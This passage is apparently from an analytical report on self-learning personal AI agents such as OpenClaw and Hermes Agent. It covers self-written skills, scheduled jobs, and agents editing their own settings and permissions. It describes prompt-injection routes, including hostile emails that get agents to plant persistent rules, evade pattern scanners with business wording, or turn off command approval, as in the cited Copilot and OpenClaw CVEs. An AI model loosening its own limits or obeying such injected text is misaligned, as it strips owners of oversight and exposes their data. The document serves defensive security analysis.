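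OpenClaw's June announcement, the *Skill Workshop* blog post, presented review as the whole point of the feature. The agent saved its draft as PROPOSAL.md, which the harness did not load as a skill, and the owner could use it, ask for changes or skip it. OpenClaw argued that an owner can ignore one bad answer, while a bad skill can carry the same mistake into future work. "A skill is not just Markdown," the company wrote. "It changes future behavior." OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* documentation page of 24 June used a Monday inbox routine called morning-catchup as its example. If the agent itself tried to apply a proposal, the owner got an approval prompt.

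By 15 July, OpenClaw's *Self-learning* page listed a new default that let the agent apply a proposal during a conversation without that extra prompt. Background reviews could still only draft proposals. Rudolph announced version 2026.8.1 on 30 August. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes, new and unconfigured installations start in automatic mode, while upgraded ones keep their existing choice. Two owners on the same version can therefore have agents that behave differently.

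The September design had the fewest checks. Background reviews in automatic mode used ordinary file and shell tools. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning and approval settings* page, the file tools were confined to the folder for learned skills, but that restriction did not apply to shell commands. OpenClaw did not scan these edits, which no person would review, or save the earlier version, and it advised owners to rely on backups. It did both for proposals awaiting a person's decision, according to its *How Skill Workshop works* page from the same month.

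By late November OpenClaw had restored the automatic checks. Background reviews no longer have working file or shell tools. The scanner checks every change to a learned skill, and OpenClaw saves the previous version before applying the change. OpenClaw also retired the weekly skill review that it had documented in September. It has not restored the default requirement that the owner approve a change before it takes effect.

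By default, background reviews run in "auto" mode and apply changes at once. Owners can instead choose "propose" mode, which saves drafts for them to apply or discard, or "off" mode, which stops the reviews. The agent can write learned skills on request in every mode, so an operator who wants none has to deny it the skill_workshop tool.

### What an owner on Telegram sees

When a background review changes a skill, OpenClaw adds a "Learned" row with an Undo button to the chat in its browser app, the Control UI. It sends notices to the messaging channel only if someone has turned on the channelNotices setting, and it never sends them to Slack. By default, an owner who uses only Telegram or WhatsApp therefore gets no notice, even if the change affects the agent's work, for example by making its drafts shorter.

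The owner can reverse a change by typing "undo" in the conversation, even when notices are off, but an owner who doesn't know about the change has no reason to type it. A more precise command reverses everything a particular review did, but it requires an ID that comes with the notice. The owner can also ask the agent what it has learned, though the answer comes from the same model that wrote the skills.

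Switching notices on is of limited help because the model that changes a skill also writes the reason for the change. Each notice is one line with the skill's name and that short reason. If an email misled the model into making a harmful edit, the notice might well describe something sensible, such as a tidier sorting rule.

OpenClaw doesn't announce drafts in "propose" mode either, so an owner on a messaging app has to remember to send `/learn drafts`. The agent then reads the waiting drafts, recommends which to keep and asks before saving any. Once 50 drafts are waiting, further reviews save nothing new.

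OpenClaw lets operators set an allowlist that blocks any skill not on it, but learned skills are exempt, which operators may not expect. If an operator restricts an agent to a calendar skill and a mail skill, the agent can still write itself a third and use it. The exemption presumably exists because operators can't list a skill before it has been written, but it means the allowlist is not a full list of the procedures the agent may follow. To hide a learned skill, an operator has to archive it or turn off the whole plugin.

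### Hermes Agent and the Curator

Hermes Agent also writes skills freely by default, and its background review has a wider reach. The agent creates, edits and deletes skills with a tool called skill_manage, and the system prompt asks it to record any workflow that took effort to work out. CodeCut's *Hermes Agent Can Write Its Own Skills* describes a hands-on test in which the agent solved a multi-step debugging task and automatically saved the method as a skill. An owner can't judge from one successful task how often Hermes saves a wrong method.

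Hermes has an approval setting, write_approval, that holds every skill change until a person accepts or rejects it, whether the change came from a conversation or a background review. Nous Research's *Skills System* page gave its default as "false" in October 2026. The owner can approve changes from a messaging app, but Hermes shows only part of a long change there, so the owner needs a computer to read all of it. A setting independent of write_approval scans the agent's own skills for dangerous patterns.

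The projects differ most in which skills a background review may edit. OpenClaw limits it to skills the agent wrote. Hermes can rewrite any skill it learns from, including one the owner wrote by hand, one installed from a public hub, or one the owner has pinned, since pinning only prevents deletion and archiving. Nous Research's *Curator* page explains that a lesson should go into the skill that governs the task, whoever wrote that skill. This avoids creating a second skill with conflicting advice. But once a review has edited an installed skill, Hermes treats the skill as locally modified and stops overwriting it during updates, so the owner doesn't automatically get the publisher's later security fixes.

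The Curator is the clean-up process that keeps learned skills from piling up. It runs when seven days have passed since its last run and the agent has been idle for two hours. It marks a skill as stale after 14 days without use and archives it after 30, and the owner can restore archived skills. None of this needs a language model. A model can also merge overlapping skills, but this step is off by default because it costs money on every run and makes broad changes to the collection. The Curator has changed since May, when Nous Research gave the limits as 30 and 90 days and described a model review as an ordinary part of each run.

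The Curator manages only skills that the background review created, plus any that the owner hands over. Skills the agent wrote during a conversation count as the owner's. Hermes records this distinction in a field called `created_by`, but Nous Research cautions that the field shows only whether the Curator may manage a skill, so it can't be used to determine who wrote it.

OpenClaw also archives learned skills after 30 days without activity. This sort of clean-up removes a planted skill that is never used, but not one that alters a weekly task, because that skill is used every week. On Hermes, a skill attached to the Monday job would stay even if the owner paused the job for months, because the Curator skips any skill that a scheduled job refers to.

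### The case for letting the agent write, and the case against

Both projects are meant to save the owner from explaining the same task twice. Requiring approval works against that, because the agent learns nothing from a draft that nobody reads. Nous Research presents approval as an option for secure environments, for small models that misjudge what they have learned, and for owners who simply want to watch.

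OpenClaw made a more explicit argument in September, on its *Self-learning* page under the heading "Why auto is safe to default". It said that the review's file tools were confined to the folder for learned skills, that the review had no more permissions than the original conversation, that it ran separately from the agent's other work, and that the model read the relevant files in full and checked its own edits. The limits on files and permissions reduce the damage a bad review can do. Running the review separately is mainly a convenience, and the last safeguard relies on the model's judgement, which is what an attacker tries to influence. OpenClaw conceded that an agent could still make an incorrect edit.

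A better argument, based on the November design, is that a review can make one change with one tool, and the owner can reverse it. But restoring a skill's old text doesn't undo what the agent did with the new text. If a bad skill misfiled invoices on three Mondays, the owner still has to go through three weeks of mail.

A more serious objection is that the review receives the same conversation the agent did, so whatever misled the agent can also mislead the review. When an owner asks the agent in chat to sort the inbox, strangers' emails become part of that conversation. OpenClaw's July design sensibly treated the history as untrusted evidence rather than instructions, but models don't reliably keep the two apart. Taking away the review's other tools stops it from sending an email itself, but a misled review can still write a skill that gets a later session, with all its tools working, to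 send one.

The ClawHub registry's automated assessment of *Self Improvement*, a third-party skill that has the agent log its own lessons, raises a similar concern. It warns that incorrect or prompt-like entries can persist, and recommends that the user review them before they go into long-term files. The cases differ in that *Self Improvement* can copy lessons into files that OpenClaw loads in every session, whereas the agent opens a learned skill only when a task calls for it. Still, OpenClaw itself argued in June for review before use.

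How much this matters depends on what the agent reads. If it works mostly on its owner's files, automatic learning with notices switched on looks like a reasonable trade-off. For an agent that reads mail from strangers, OpenClaw's advice from May still seems right, and "propose" mode fits it better than the current default.

### Scripts, scanners and marketplaces

Scripts are the riskier part of a learned skill because the agent can run them without reading them. They were also the riskier part in the live test by Wang, Tu and colleagues. If the text of the inbox skill said to forward every invoice to an unfamiliar address, the model might find that odd and ask about it, but if a script did the forwarding, the model might see only the word "done" in the output.

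Scripts can also use credentials that the model never handles. On Hermes, a skill can declare that it needs an API key. Once the owner supplies the key, Hermes passes it to the environment where the skill's scripts run. This is good practice because it keeps the key out of the chat, but a script that the background review later adds to the same skill could also use the key.

A script can cause trouble without an attacker. For example, if the agent writes a weekly script that archives every message containing the word "unsubscribe", it will archive the newsletters but also any letter from the landlord's mailing system that includes the word. A model reading the letter might have left it in the inbox. Scripts do have the advantage of doing the same thing each time, and a person who can read code can check one before its first run, though neither project requires this by default.

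Scanners are the main automatic check on both text and scripts, and they look for patterns. OpenClaw published its rules in May. Five kinds of content blocked a proposal:

- text that tells the agent to ignore earlier instructions
- references to system prompts or hidden instructions
- encouragement to get around tool approvals
- a download fed straight into a command shell
- code that appears to send environment data, where programs often keep their keys, over the network

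Commands that delete whole folders drew only a warning, and in September warnings still did not block a proposal. This leniency is understandable, since many legitimate scripts delete files and pattern matching can't determine whether the owner wanted those files deleted. But this kind of scanner is unlikely to catch a harmful instruction written in ordinary business language. For example, "Send a copy of each invoice to the accounts address below" breaks none of the five rules. Line breaks can also affect detection, and version 2026.8.1 included a fix to detect an injection split across several lines. The current scanner reports which line broke which rule, which helps an agent reword its proposal whether it is following an injected instruction or has made an innocent mistake.

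Skills from public marketplaces carry the same risks, and they are written by strangers. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* on malicious skills on ClawHub, including two macOS infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other private data. The total may be higher. Hermes scans every skill it installs from a hub and applies stricter rules to community sources than to registries it trusts. An owner can override lesser findings, but not a verdict of "dangerous". According to the release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, OpenClaw introduced a stricter default that blocks the installation of plugins, and of the extra software some skills need, after a critical finding or a failed scan. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, its Enterprise customers have been able to turn on automatic scanning of third-party skills since 6 August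 2026.

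## Schedules and runs with nobody present

A false memory or a bad skill does nothing until the agent next runs. An owner who starts a run by writing to the agent is at least there to see the reply, but personal agents also start themselves in two ways. A timed job, usually called a cron job after the Unix scheduler, runs a stored task at set times. A heartbeat wakes the agent about every half hour to check whether anything needs attention. OpenClaw now calls timed jobs "automations", though the old `cron` command still works, according to its *Automations* page.

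### What the Monday job stores and loads

For the Monday inbox job, OpenClaw saves a record with roughly these parts:

- a name, such as "Monday inbox"
- a schedule, `0 8 * * 1` (minute 0, hour 8, any date, any month, Monday), and a time zone
- the prompt, in the agent's own words
- the kind of session to use
- the tools the job may use
- the chat that should receive the result

Where OpenClaw uses a database, Hermes Agent keeps its jobs in a file called jobs.json, according to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*.

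The record does not include the conversation. If the owner mentioned in passing that mail from a sister should not be moved, Monday's run will have that instruction only if the agent put it in the prompt or saved it elsewhere.

At eight on Monday, the Gateway, OpenClaw's always-on main process, starts the job. If the job is isolated, as background chores usually are, the Gateway opens a session with an empty conversation. It then loads the workspace's start-up files, such as AGENTS.md, and gives the model the stored prompt. The agent reads the weekend's mail, writes the drafts and reports to the chat. In early December 2026, OpenClaw's *How automations work* page gave the default time limit for such a run as 60 minutes.

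A scheduled job's prompt stays as the agent wrote it, while the files the agent reads along with it keep changing. If an attacker adds a line to AGENTS.md on Thursday, that line affects the job on Monday, even though nobody has edited the job.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat has no particular task. In January 2026, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, the default prompt in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) had the agent read HEARTBEAT.md, consider outstanding tasks and sometimes check up on its owner during the daytime. digitalknk's *HEARTBEAT.md Example* shows the kinds of checks owners put in that file, such as a calendar scan every two hours, an hourly review of background tasks and a daily system check.

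By October the checklist had moved out of the workspace. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* page describes a note called monitor scratch, which is attached to the heartbeat job, and a more cautious default prompt. Under that prompt, the agent should follow the note if there is one, should not "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", and should send nothing if nothing needs attention. This improves on the January wording, which came close to encouraging the agent to find work in old text, but it is still an instruction that the model may not follow.

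OpenClaw's default heartbeat interval is 30 minutes, or an hour with some Anthropic logins. At 30 minutes, the agent wakes 336 times a week. Each heartbeat runs in the agent's main session, with its conversation history, unless the owner chooses a fresh session for each one. A hostile email that the agent read during a chat may therefore still be in the model's context at the next heartbeat. If the agent chooses not to announce a heartbeat's result, OpenClaw can still carry that result into the owner's next conversation.

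### What a schedule adds to the risk

According to OpenClaw's *Manage automations* page, deleting a conversation leaves its linked jobs in place, so an owner who deletes a suspicious exchange doesn't remove the jobs it created. Archiving the conversation disables them, which is the reverse of what most people would guess. OpenClaw's browser app warns about this before either action. Switching the computer off doesn't cancel a job either, because by default OpenClaw catches up on runs it missed while it was off.

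Nobody is watching when a scheduled job runs, so the model has no one to ask and may be more likely to guess. The email attacks by Zhang and colleagues succeeded somewhat more often on OpenClaw when the agent checked mail in the background than when the owner asked it to. That gap comes from one model, so it is weak evidence that background runs are easier to attack, though it is better evidence that they are no harder to attack.

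It is also normal for a background run to send no message, so a user can't tell from Telegram whether the agent found nothing during a heartbeat or followed an injected instruction to stay quiet.

### Why cleaning one file fails

Suppose an email misleads the agent into saving a false rule in USER.md that invoices from a certain supplier need no checking. Before anyone notices, the agent updates the Monday job and adds the same rule to the job's prompt. On Tuesday the owner finds the rule in USER.md and deletes it, but the copy in the job's prompt remains.

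The following Monday, the harness loads the clean file together with the old prompt. The agent follows the rule because the prompt contains it, and it may also write the rule back into USER.md, mistaking it for one of its owner's preferences. If the attacker got an explicit instruction to restore the rule into the job, the agent can restore it without making that mistake. A job that runs a script can restore the rule without a model.

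A scheduled job can also take instructions from outside its prompt. OpenClaw gives automations scratch notes that their own runs can write, so an agent misled in one run can leave a message for the next. Some jobs reuse a named session and carry its history from week to week. The agent may also have saved a rule in a skill that the job uses.

It is safer to disable scheduled jobs first, then clean the files, prompts, notes and skills before switching anything back on. If the owner cleans the files first, a job can run and undo the cleanup before it is disabled, especially if it runs every few minutes. In OpenClaw, disabling a job also cancels a run already under way.

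### Rights at creation or rights at run time

A job needs permission to read mail, use tools and spend money, and there are two obvious moments from which to take that permission.

One option is for the job to keep the rights its creator had when making it. The job then behaves predictably, but later permission changes don't affect it. If the owner creates the Monday job in January and withdraws the agent's mail access in March, the job keeps reading mail.

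The other option is to use whatever rights the agent has when the job runs. If the owner withdraws access in March, the job loses it, but the job also gains any access the owner grants later. If the owner lets the agent send mail in April so that it can follow up with a plumber, the Monday job can send mail from then on, under a prompt written when it could only draft.

The safest rule is to allow only what both moments allow:

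*A(run) = A(created) ∩ A(now)*

In January the job had the permissions {read, draft}. In April the agent has {read, draft, send}, but the job still gets {read, draft}. If the owner withdraws the read permission in May, the job is left with {draft} and can no longer do its work. The drawbacks of this rule are that old jobs don't gain new permissions until someone revises them, and that tightening one setting can break jobs the owner had forgotten.

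OpenClaw comes fairly close to this for ordinary agent jobs. A job can use at most the tools listed when it was created, and OpenClaw checks the job's current authority again at launch. Where several people share an installation, deleting a job's owner stops the job's next run. An administrator can offer the job to someone else, but it switches to that person's account only after they accept.

Command jobs run a fixed command without a model. In June, OpenClaw let only administrators create them, but the agent's command approvals and tool lists didn't apply when they ran. OpenClaw now warns that anyone who can define a command job can make the Gateway start a process with the Gateway's privileges on the computer. That process could read credentials or rewrite configuration files. An operator can block command and script jobs with a switch that is set when the Gateway starts and that the Gateway's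 configuration can't change. The switch doesn't affect the shell tools that agents use in ordinary runs.

Hermes Agent's scheduler looks up model credentials when a job runs. According to Nous Research, a scheduler started as a system service can read a different credentials file from the one the owner's terminal uses, so a job that worked when the owner tested it by hand can fail when the scheduler runs it.

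### The Trail of Bits audit

A permission check at launch doesn't catch changes made during the run. If an agent checks its permission only at eight and the owner disconnects the mail account at five past, the agent could continue for most of an hour.

OpenClaw describes the security firm Trail of Bits' examination of its code as a broad audit, carried out through an OpenAI programme. Trail of Bits used OpenAI's Codex to help find flaws, and its own experts then reviewed them. Security engineers in the programme review findings before they reach a project's maintainers, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. The figures in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary dated 21 September, come from OpenClaw's post on the audit.

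| Severity | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Critical | 0 |
| High | 2 |
| Medium | 16 |
| Low | 6 |
| Total | 24 |

In versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 (a long-term support release), OpenClaw fixed every issue it could act on. ClawBeat does not break down the 24 issues by feature, so it is unclear how many affected scheduled jobs.

Three kinds of mistake recurred. Permissions got lost as a request passed through several steps. The same thing had more than one internal name, which led to inconsistencies. And the program sometimes checked one resource or action, then used another. Scheduled work creates many opportunities for all three, because a job may start a session, which may start a helper agent, long after the original request.

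Most importantly, revoking access must stop work already under way. A check at the start of a run can't detect that permission was withdrawn later. Either the agent needs to pass the check again before each consequential action, or the harness needs to end the run as soon as someone withdraws permission.

By December, OpenClaw ended a run when the job lost its authority, but an ordinary configuration change still took effect only on the next run. An owner may not know which kind of change they are making, so it is sensible to press Stop as well after tightening any setting during a run, although neither step takes back an email the agent has already sent.

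### Safeguards and their costs

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten or planted job can last, but it also stops useful jobs, perhaps while the owner is on holiday and relying on them. A 90-day limit allows about 13 runs of a weekly job but 4,320 runs of one that repeats every half hour, so for frequent jobs it would make more sense to limit the number of runs. OpenClaw deletes one-time jobs after they succeed, but its guide describes no equivalent for recurring ones, so owners have to arrange their own reviews.

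Owners also need a job list they can read. By default, OpenClaw's command-line list shows only enabled jobs. *D23 排程到底傳了什麼、有沒有發出去* (yeelongma, 2026), a tutorial, points out that the list shows a job's name and status but not what it tells the agent. A harmful job called "Morning brief" would therefore look fine in the list. Owners need a second command to see the prompt and a third to see the run history. OpenClaw keeps that history for seven days, so for a weekly job the owner will usually find only the latest run. Reading every prompt takes a few minutes a month, which seems worth it for an agent with access to mail.

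Asking the owner to confirm a job before creating it would catch some problems earlier. When an owner keeps asking for the same thing, OpenClaw has the agent offer to schedule it, restate the plan in plain words and wait for a yes. The agent then creates the job and runs it once as a visible test. OpenClaw enables the job immediately, arguing that a disabled job waiting for approval would be easy to forget and would never report a failure. That is a fair point about reliability, but the request for confirmation is only guidance to the model. The description the owner approves can also differ from the stored record the scheduler follows, even without an attack. The June documentation includes a schedule that apparently meant "the 15th, if it's a Monday" but ran on every 15th and every Monday.

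Limiting a run's tools reduces what it can do if it is misled. The Monday job needs to read mail and save drafts. Without file-writing or shell tools, it can't directly save a false rule to USER.md, though it also can't save anything it learns. Without a way to send mail, it can't forward an invoice. This works only if drafting and sending are separate tools, since a single tool that does both would give the job both abilities or neither. Some restrictions are broader. OpenAI's *Automations* page warns that when Codex, its coding agent, runs in read-only mode, tool calls fail if they need to change files, use the network or work with other apps.

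The strictest option is to deny the scheduling tool to any agent that reads untrusted content. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* page recommended this in October, along with denying the settings tool (which the harness already reserves for the owner) and the tools for starting or messaging other sessions. Denying the session tools matters because an agent without the scheduling tool could otherwise ask another agent to create the scheduled job.

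This advice is awkward for a personal agent, because the agent that reads strangers' email is usually the one the owner asks to schedule a Monday job, and it could no longer do so. The owner would have to create the job in the browser app or on the command line, or keep a second agent for scheduling that never reads the mail. That is a small inconvenience for someone with three or four stable jobs, but a much larger one for someone who sets reminders by text message all day. The ban also doesn't protect existing jobs, which still load whatever the mail-reading agent has written to its files. On Hermes Agent, an agent with no scheduling tool might still be able to edit jobs.json with its file tools, so that gap would need closing too.

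## Settings that hold the agent's own permissions

An agent that can edit its own job file can get around a ban on scheduling, and if it can edit its settings file, it can remove the ban. OpenClaw's settings file, openclaw.json, holds ordinary preferences, such as which model to use, along with the rules on whether commands need approval, whether tools run in a sandbox, and which network addresses the agent may reach. An owner who says "Use the cheaper model for newsletters" is asking the agent to edit that file, and an agent that can edit all of it can also change its own permissions.

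A bad setting is worse than a bad memory because the harness applies settings without relying on the model to follow them. A false line in MEMORY.md affects a session only if the model acts on it, while a setting that turns off approval takes effect every time.

Suppose an owner wrongly approves 2% of harmful requests. If an attacker gets the agent to propose ten harmful commands, the owner will approve an average of 0.2 of them. If all ten requests are instead to turn approval off, the chance that the owner approves at least one is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, and from then on the agent can run any command without asking. If the agent can change the setting without approval, the owner has no chance to refuse the change.

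### The GitHub Copilot flaw and MITRE's investigation

The problem is older than OpenClaw. In the summer of 2025, Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a post on a security blog, described a flaw in Microsoft's coding assistant. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-53773, an identifier for a publicly known vulnerability. Copilot could write to files in the project folder without approval, including one that held the code editor's settings. An experimental setting, available in ordinary installations, turned off all confirmations. Hidden text in source code or a web page could therefore get Copilot to turn on that setting and then run commands on the developer's computer without approval.

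The blog reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August. In an assessment that month, included in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-53773* record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the technical impact as "total" but listed no exploitation. The fix may have been incomplete. In a social media post from November 2025, collected by the security company Intruder, a user reported bypassing the fix and said that Microsoft had released another patch. A single post is thin evidence, but it would fit the blog's account, since the blog had found other files that Copilot could use in a similar way. These included the settings of other agents in the same project folder, so an agent that can't loosen its own limits might still loosen another agent's.

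One remedy is to ignore permissions set somewhere the agent can easily write to. Claude Code does this for "auto" mode, which reduces the number of permission prompts. If a project's own settings file turns auto mode on, Claude Code ignores that setting and uses its built-in default.

In February 2026, MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, published an investigation of four OpenClaw incidents (MITRE, 2026). MITRE listed changes to an agent's configuration among the common techniques, along with prompt injection and misuse of the agent's tools. In one incident, a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker change the configuration, turn off user confirmation and run commands outside the sandbox. MITRE suggested mitigations for most of the techniques in its table, but for modified configuration it wrote only "Still Under Investigation".

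### Three OpenClaw advisories

Until later in 2026, OpenClaw agents could change settings through a tool called `gateway`, which was available only in sessions acting for the owner. That restriction didn't stop prompt injection, because an agent reading email for its owner was in such a session. OpenClaw fixed three flaws in the tool in about four weeks. The scores use the 0–10 Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scale.

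| Flaw | What the agent could change | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-41349 | Whether commands need approval | High, 8.2 | 2026.3.28 |
| CVE-2026-45001 | Sandbox policy, plugins, Gateway login and encryption, outside tool servers, network and file protections | Medium, 6.0 | 2026.4.20 |
| CVE-2026-45006 | Other settings for command execution, network traffic, credential forwarding, memory indexing and operator policy | High, 8.8 | 2026.4.23 |

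The simplest flaw let the agent turn off command approval without the owner noticing, according to OSV's *GHSA-v3qc-wrwx-j3pw* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities. OpenClaw's maintainers accepted the report as a real flaw instead of closing it on the grounds that the owner trusts the agent.

The security company VulnCheck gave the same flaw a higher score, 8.7, in OSV's *CVE-2026-41349* (2026). In their advisory, the maintainers assumed an attacker with local access and counted only the unauthorised change itself. VulnCheck assumed a remote attacker and also counted data theft and system disruption. The higher score seems closer to an owner's real exposure, because an attacker would change the setting only to do something else afterwards.

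By the time of the next flaw, the tool had a guard that blocked the model from changing certain settings. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) lists what the guard missed, including the sandbox policy. An agent that couldn't turn off command approval could therefore still have weakened the sandbox its commands ran in. The fix extended the guard to more settings. It also blocked two indirect ways of changing a protected setting, through an override for one agent or an edit to a single entry in a list.

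Judging by the version numbers, that repair lasted three days. According to OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), the guard relied on a denylist that developers maintained by hand. The list blocked only the settings it named, so the model could change any new setting until someone added it. OpenClaw kept adding settings, and the list fell behind. Changes to the unlisted settings could survive a restart.

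OpenClaw replaced the denylist with an allowlist. The agent could then change only a few prompt and model settings, and whether it waits for someone to mention it before replying in a group chat. (OpenClaw's documentation from May, which still described only a few protected entries, had apparently not caught up.)

Developers will forget to update an allowlist too, but they are more likely to find out. A dangerous setting missing from a denylist causes no visible problem until someone exploits it, whereas a harmless setting missing from an allowlist makes the agent refuse a reasonable request, and the owner complains. OpenClaw seems to have run into something like this, since its listed changes for version 2026.8.1 include adding the default model to the allowlist and explaining why the tool refuses protected settings.

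The April 20 flaw was scored 6.0 under version 4 of CVSS and the April 23 flaw 8.8 under version 3.1, so the gap doesn't show that the later flaw was much worse. The lower score also reflects an assumption that an attack needs particular conditions and some involvement from the user. Both flaws let a misled model save changes to settings that belonged to the operator.

### Delegated changes and permission modes

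By October 2026, OpenClaw had removed the ability to write settings from the `gateway` tool altogether. The tool can still read them, restart the program, start an update the owner asked for, and clean up after updates. For other lasting changes to settings, the agent uses a tool called `openclaw`. The process works like this, with some details from OpenClaw's late November documentation:

1. The agent sends its request to a built-in setup agent. This is a separate model session whose only tool offers a fixed set of operations.
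2. The setup agent turns the request into one of those operations, such as changing a named setting, installing a plugin or creating another agent. OpenClaw calls these typed operations. Because each has a known form, the harness can check it before anything changes, which is harder with free edits to a file.
3. The harness looks up the permissions of the session that made the request. Depending on those permissions, it approves the change or asks a person.
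4. Just before making the change, the harness checks that the session still has the authority for it. If the owner has stopped the run in the meantime, an earlier approval no longer counts.

The outcome of step 3 depends on the session's permission mode. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* described four in October:

| Mode | Access to files | Commands that need a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read within the session's folder | Refused |
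| Guarded | Read and write within the folder | A person decides |
| Workspace | Read and write within the folder | A model allows them, denies them or asks a person |
| Full | Unrestricted, apart from separate limits such as a sandbox | Run without review |

By default, the agent has full access unless someone has configured a stricter policy or a sandbox. With full access, the harness applies permitted changes without a prompt, so an owner who has kept the defaults may never be asked to approve a settings change.

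This default is recent. In documentation dated 30 August, OpenClaw required the operator to approve every change that an ordinary agent delegated, in an interface separate from the chat. By 9 September, full access authorised such changes without a prompt. Permissions over commands show a similar mismatch between advice and default. In July, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended "auto" mode for coding agents that need useful access to the computer. OpenClaw explained elsewhere that in this mode, commands that match fixed rules run at once and a model reviews the others, with a person as the fallback. The July documentation reserved full mode for people who "intentionally want the no-approval posture", but owners who never open the settings now get full mode by default.

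### Should the owner's trust extend to the agent?

The maintainers defend the default in OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a page from September. OpenClaw is for one person, or for a team whose members trust each other. They call letting the agent run commands without prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". They also close reports of prompt injection that doesn't get past a policy, a login or a sandbox. They advise users to decide who can message the agent and where it can act, and then to limit the damage it could do if someone manipulates the model, which they should assume is possible.

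A good argument for this position is that the owner installed the agent to run commands the owner could also run on the same computer. If the agent already has a shell and unrestricted file access, an approval prompt on the settings tool adds little protection, because openclaw.json is an ordinary file on that computer. A misled agent could try to edit the file directly, and preventing that requires running the agent in a sandbox or denying it write access to the file.

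Critics reply that the owner trusts a person, while the request comes from a model that may have just read a stranger's email. In February, MITRE objected that a single agent both read untrusted text and carried out high-privilege actions, and that destructive actions required no approval. Embrace The Red wanted a person to approve file changes before Copilot made them. Both objections predate OpenClaw's current default, but they apply to it.

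OpenClaw accepts part of this argument. According to the advisory on the outgrown denylist, as reproduced by OSV, the model "is not a trusted principal under OpenClaw's security model". Under full access, however, the model's request carries the authority of the owner's session. The check in step 4 can confirm that the session still has permission, but not that the owner wanted the change, because a request prompted by a hostile email in the same session would have the same permission.

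The critics have the better case, at least about the default, when an agent reads mail from strangers. The maintainers' argument works for owners who understood the risk and chose it, but less well for those who connected a mailbox and accepted the installer's defaults.

Full access can also undo limits the owner set deliberately. In late November, OpenClaw warned that an agent with explicitly selected full access can change settings to let itself run code on the computer, even when the owner has denied it the tools for running commands and editing files. The default version of full access is safer in this respect because the harness takes account of the tools the agent has.

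Owners can set `autoApproveChanges` to false to require approval for delegated changes even under full access. This is worth doing for an agent that reads mail, though it doesn't stop an unsandboxed agent with a shell from editing the file. Setting it to true gives the agent standing permission to administer the installation, with the same risk of enabling code execution. Only an operator can widen this grant, either directly or by approving the exact change.

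### Tighten freely, never loosen

That last restriction follows a more general rule, which is that an agent may tighten its own limits but never loosen them. If *P* is the set of things the agent may do now and *P′* is the set after a change, the agent may make the change on its own only if

*P′ ⊆ P*

An agent with the permissions {read, draft, send} may reduce them to {read, draft} on its own, but it needs the owner's approval to get "send" back. It also needs approval to go from {read, draft} to {read, send}, because the new set, though no larger, includes a permission the agent didn't have.

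Tightening and loosening a limit are treated differently because mistakes have different consequences. If an agent wrongly tightens a limit, some task fails and the owner can restore the permission, but wrongly loosening one may remove the check that would have caught the agent's next mistake.

OpenClaw already follows the rule in several places. An override for one message can make an explicit session mode stricter but not more permissive. Converting older sessions' restrictive command policies to the new modes doesn't give those sessions broader access to commands. The computer that runs the commands can have its own approval rules, which take precedence over the main settings. An explicit choice of full mode overrides those rules, but only an administrator can make that choice.

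The rule is harder to apply to settings that aren't plainly looser or stricter. Switching to a cheaper model changes no permissions, but the cheaper model may be easier to mislead. OpenClaw's plugins run inside the Gateway and can do much of what it can, so installing one may do more than add a feature. Adding someone to the list of people who may message the agent gives the agent no new tools, but it lets another person use the ones it has. It seems sensible to treat unclear cases as loosening and ask the owner.

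Tightening permissions can do harm too. A hostile email could persuade an agent to give up its access to the calendar on the morning of its owner's flight. It could also get the agent to stop sending alerts, which would reduce what the agent can do but hide later problems from the owner. The agent should therefore be unable to switch off reports and alerts, even though the formula would allow it.

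A subtler problem is that permissions which only the owner can restore tend to shrink. Suppose the agent turns off its network access before opening a suspicious document. This is a good precaution, but the agent can't turn the access back on afterwards. After this has happened a few times, the owner may well choose full access to be rid of the trouble. Temporary limits avoid this:

*P(now) = P(owner) ∩ P(temporary)*

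A temporary limit can apply only to a risky task, leaving the owner's permission settings unchanged. When the task ends, the harness removes the limit, so the agent never has to loosen its own permissions. OpenClaw's overrides for a single message work similarly.

### "Stop asking me every time"

The rule is inconvenient even when the owner's request is legitimate. Suppose an owner has chosen guarded mode, and the Monday inbox job runs a small script to count unpaid invoices. The agent asks for approval each week, and after the fourth Monday the owner writes, "Stop asking me every time."

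The owner has the right to ask the agent to loosen a limit on its own permissions. But a stranger could put the same words in an email, and the model can't reliably tell the two requests apart. So the agent should prepare the change and leave the decision to a control that the model can't operate.

By late November, OpenClaw required the owner to approve delegated settings changes in restricted sessions. The owner gets a summary of the change in the chat and approves it by pressing a button or sending an `/approve` command with the request's ID. Typing "yes" doesn't work. If the owner doesn't respond within ten minutes, the request expires and the agent has to submit a new one. An owner who wants the agent to stop asking for permission has to approve that change too, but only once.

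It is harder to decide what the owner meant. The agent could offer at least three changes:

- permission for this job to run this exact script
- workspace mode, in which a model reviews commands and asks the owner only about some of them
- full access, which ends OpenClaw's approval prompts for commands and by default for delegated settings changes too

All three readings would reduce the interruptions, and an agent that is eager to please might choose full access because it removes the most. But the owner complained about one script, so the safest reading is the smallest change that would have prevented those prompts. The agent can offer more if the owner is still annoyed. Too narrow a reading is also risky, because people who see many prompts start approving them without looking.

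OpenClaw has supported the narrow version since release 2026.8.1, which lets an owner give a recurring job a standing grant for an exact command. According to the release notes, the approvals page shows which job has the grant, the command it covers and how often the job has used it. If the owner revokes the grant, the job needs approval again the next time it starts the command. Where a command runs a script, the harness checks that the script's contents still match what the owner reviewed, so if the agent rewrites the invoice counter, the old approval doesn't cover the new version. The check doesn't cover everything the script depends on, such as other software that may change.

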